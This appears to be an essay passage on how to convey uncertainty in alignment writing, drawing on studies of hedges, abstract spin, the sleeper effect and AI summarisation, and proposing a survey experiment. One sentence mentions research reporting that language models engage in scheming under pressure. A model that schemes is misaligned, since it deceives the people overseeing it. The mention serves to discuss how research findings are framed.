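Experiments on hedges have had mixed results. *From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies in which hedges made an argument seem less sound, its author less credible and readers less likely to accept it. But in another study, people rated descriptions of medical research as more trustworthy when they included hedges. Stokes and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how much confidence readers think is reasonable. People know that a single medical study seldom settles a question, so a description without hedges may sound like salesmanship.

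If that explanation is right, readers of alignment writing would react differently to the same hedge. A LessWrong regular who thinks nobody can be sure about superintelligence might trust an author more for writing "may", while a newcomer who expects experts to know the answer might trust the author less. Existing studies don't show which reaction is more common.

Stokes and colleagues also mention older work in which moderately confident arguments persuaded people more than very confident or unconfident ones. If this also holds for alignment writing, an author who wants to persuade has a motive to sound about 70% sure whatever they believe. The confidence readers see would then reflect the author's skill at persuasion more than the evidence.

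Their own experiments show why it is risky to judge a format by how people feel about it. People made decisions using uncertain forecasts of overnight temperatures, presented as charts, text or speech. Those who read text made fairly rational decisions but had less confidence in them. People trusted speech the most, although it sometimes led to risky decisions. If the result carries over to podcasts, where people often discuss P(doom), listeners may trust what they hear more than they should.

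### Caveats near the claim and far from it

Many people read only the abstract of a paper, so its wording matters. In 2014, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues published a randomised trial of how favourable wording in abstracts affects clinicians. They chose reports of cancer trials whose abstracts made the treatment sound promising even though it had no statistically significant effect on the main outcome. Half of the 300 clinicians read an original abstract, and the others read a version that the researchers had rewritten to remove the spin.

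Clinicians who read the original version rated the treatment as more beneficial, by about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true difference could be anywhere from trivial to fairly large. But they also rated the trial as less rigorous and were keener to read the full article, so they may have sensed that something was wrong.

The wording influenced these readers even though they had medical training and could see the results in the abstract. Someone who reads that language models "readily engage" in scheming has less protection from being misled if the abstract doesn't mention that the researchers told the models nothing else mattered.

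In 2019, Lewis Bott and colleagues showed people science news stories with and without caveats. Readers recognised the caveats as signs of caution and didn't find the stories any less interesting. Authors sometimes leave caveats out of prominent places for fear of boring people, which seems to be a poor reason when they are writing for the public. Conference reviewers might still punish an author for a caveat in the abstract.

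Neither team tested the effect of moving a caveat from the abstract to the end of a paper. Their results suggest that it would matter, because abstracts influence people and people notice caveats they come across. To take invented numbers, suppose that an abstract leaves readers with 80% credence in a claim, and that reading the caveat would lower this to 60%. If the caveat is in the Limitations section and only one reader in four gets that far, the average credence is 75%. Putting the caveat in the abstract would lower the average to 60%.

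By the same reasoning, a tag at the top of a post is better than a list of weaknesses at the bottom, but only if the tag is as informative. A vague tag that everyone reads could easily lower average credence less than a specific caveat that one reader in four reads. If "exploratory" lowered every reader's credence from 80% to 77%, the average would still be higher than with the distant caveat.

### What readers remember

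A reader who takes a warning seriously may have forgotten it by the time they use the claim. Psychologists call one version of this the sleeper effect. Someone reads a persuasive message along with a reason to discount it, such as a note that its author is unreliable. At first, the note makes them less persuaded. Later, they remember the argument but no longer connect it with the note, and they become more persuaded than they were when they first read it.

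Suppose a post raises Nadia's credence in a claim from 30% to 60%, but she reads at the end that the author has lost confidence in the main evidence, so she goes back to 30%. A month later, she has learned nothing new about the claim, but she remembers the argument well and has mostly forgotten the retraction. If someone asks her about the claim, she says 45%.

Researchers first noticed the effect during the Second World War, when they tested an American army propaganda film on soldiers. The film influenced the soldiers' opinions more nine weeks after they saw it than five days after. Later researchers often failed to reproduce the effect, and some recommended giving up on it.

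Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 sets of data to find out when the sleeper effect happens, meaning that people come to agree more with a message as a warning about it wears off. On average, agreement among people who had received a warning rose by only 0.08 standard deviations between the first test and a later one. It rose by the same amount among people who had never seen the message, so there was no sign that the warning had worn off.

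People who received the message from a credible source, without a warning, became less persuaded over the same period, by about 0.21 standard deviations. The two groups moved closer together mainly because of this decline. If this applies to alignment posts, a confident post and a heavily qualified one may leave more similar impressions after a month than they did at first.

The averages hid a big difference between warnings given before the message and warnings given after it. Readers who were able and motivated to think about the message became more persuaded over time, by about 0.25 standard deviations, when the warning came afterwards. When it came first, the change was close to zero, even for these readers.

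So the sleeper effect is a weak objection to putting a tag at the top of a post. It could be a stronger objection to a Limitations section, which comes after the claims and has many specialist readers who care about the subject. But the effect can occur only if the warning initially cancels most of the message's influence. Many of the warnings that came last in these experiments were outright statements that the conclusion was false. A caveat such as "We tested only models with up to eight billion parameters" is much milder, and a reader who was never very worried by it has little lost belief to regain later.

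The absence of fading also doesn't show that a tag at the top works well. Kumkale and Albarracín discuss two reasons why an early warning might prevent the sleeper effect. Readers may expect the arguments to be unreliable and pay little attention to them, in which case the warning has worked, perhaps too well. Or they may start reading, find the arguments good and ignore the warning, which then has no effect that could fade.

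There is some evidence for the less flattering explanation. Kumkale and Albarracín could measure initial persuasion in 26 datasets. The message initially moved readers by only 0.11 standard deviations when the warning came last and readers were able and motivated. It moved them by 0.29 in all the other cases, which included every warning that came first. Warnings at the top may therefore have reduced initial persuasion less. But the second group also included less engaged readers who saw the warning last, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the warning's position.

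In ten of the eleven datasets that measured memory for the warning, fewer than 10% of people could recall or recognise it at the later test. In the eleventh, from an experiment in which the warning came first, 36% could. The sleeper effect was stronger where fewer people remembered the warning.

Gordon Seidoh Worley's advice to put doubts in the body of the text might avoid the problem, because readers would have to separate the doubt from the sentence before they could forget it. Two of the 72 data sets came from a similar experiment, in which the researcher put reservations in the messages themselves. Persuasion fell slightly over time for one message and rose for the other, but the margins of error were too wide to conclude much from either result.

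Even if nobody forgets a warning, it can be lost when people share the claim without it. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, an article about labels on fake news, gives the example of someone who sees a story marked as disputed and later receives it from a friend without the mark. They may recognise the story and believe it this time. The friend's other contacts never saw the mark. The same could happen when somebody copies a sentence from a tagged post.

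### AI systems that read abstracts

Many people now ask an AI system what a paper found instead of reading it. The system might repeat a claim without its caveats, especially if a paywall limits it to the abstract. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, looked for signs of this in eight journals from one publisher, on subjects from electronics to the humanities.

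Thelwall gave the full text of each article to GPT-OSS 120B, a language model from OpenAI that anyone can download. He asked it to identify the article's main result, then rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the author claimed that result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. It gave complete ratings for 14,149 of about 34,000 articles. Many of the rest had no separate discussion or conclusion.

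In six of the eight journals, the model rated the claims in the discussion as the weakest. In the humanities and social science journals, it rated the three sections about equally confident. Thelwall concludes that an AI system that has read only abstracts may be too confident about the findings.

A model that reads only abstracts may end up overconfident, but this is an inference, because Thelwall never tested such a model. The model in the study always had the full text, and its scores measure how confident each section sounded to it. A model with only abstracts could allow for their tendency to sound confident, as an experienced researcher does. The model also rated all three sections in a single answer, so what it had learned about how abstracts usually compare with discussions could have influenced the scores.

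A better test would give one copy of a model the abstract and another the whole paper, then ask each for the probability that the main claim is true. If the copy with only the abstract gave consistently higher probabilities, that would show the effect directly. To show that that copy was also too confident, researchers would need to know which claims later held up.

Paywalls are a smaller problem in alignment, where most work appears as free preprints and forum posts. An AI system can usually read the full text, including the tag and the limitations, though it may still leave them out of a summary. Abstracts can also mislead by claiming too little. The abstract of Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's paper might do this, because it claims less than the paper itself.

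### An experiment on alignment writing

Researchers could test the formats directly for the price of an ordinary online survey. They would start with an alignment author who is willing to write one argument and record a credence in its main claim. Suppose the claim is that a certain safety method will fail on the next generation of models, and the author's credence is 85%. The author would then prepare four versions with the same evidence and reasoning:

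- **Tag:** a note above the first sentence, such as "fairly confident, but I've only seen results from a few models".
- **Number:** "I put 85% on this", next to the main claim.
- **Hedges:** words such as "probably" in the sentences that the author doubts.
- **Limitations section:** a list of the main weaknesses after the conclusion.

Each participant would read one randomly chosen version and answer two questions. The first, "How likely does the author think this is?", tests whether the format conveyed the author's belief, and the researchers can score the answers against the 85%. The second, "How likely do you think it is?", measures how far the reader adopted that belief. A reader who understands the author perfectly may have good reasons to disagree, so an answer other than 85% to the second question isn't necessarily a failure of communication.

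The researchers should score each reader separately instead of comparing group averages with the author's 85%. Suppose four readers of the tag answer 100%, 95%, 75% and 70%. Their average is exactly 85%, but their answers are off by 12.5 points on average. If four readers of the hedged version all answer 80%, their average is off by 5 points, but each of them comes closer to the author's figure than any reader of the tag.

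The author's credence shouldn't be near 50%. Readers tend to interpret probability words as closer to 50% than the writer intended, so if the author's credence were 50%, a format that conveyed almost nothing could look very accurate. Ideally, the researchers would repeat the experiment with credences of 10% and 85%, and with several authors, because one argument might happen to suit one format.

The version with the number has an unfair advantage if readers are tested the same day, since they only have to copy it. A harder test would be whether they know which claim the number belongs to. The argument could include a background claim that the author is 97% sure of, and readers could estimate the author's credence in that claim too. A single tag might make them doubt both claims equally, while a hedge or a specific limitation might direct their doubt to the right one.

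A month later, the same people would answer the questions again without seeing the text. Half of them could first read the main claim quoted on its own, as they might on social media. If the sleeper effect matters here, readers of the Limitations section should become more confident over the month. Readers of the tag should change less, though they may have paid less attention to the doubt to begin with. The researchers could check this by asking everyone at the end what reservations the author had expressed.

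To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between two groups, the study would need about 250 people in each. With four groups, it would need about 1,000 people at the later test, or 1,500 at the start if a third dropped out. The typical sleeper-effect experiment had only 27 people in the group that received a warning, which helps explain why researchers argued about the effect for so long.

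The study would also benefit from recruiting both forum regulars and newcomers who have never seen an epistemic-status tag. Adam Zerner thought readers could pick up what a tag implies, while Said Achmiz thought this took years of shared culture. If Achmiz is right, the tag should work much better for regulars than for newcomers, and the number should work about equally well for both. A fifth version with no expression of doubt would show whether any of the formats is better than nothing, and the researchers could also test all five on AI systems at almost no extra cost.
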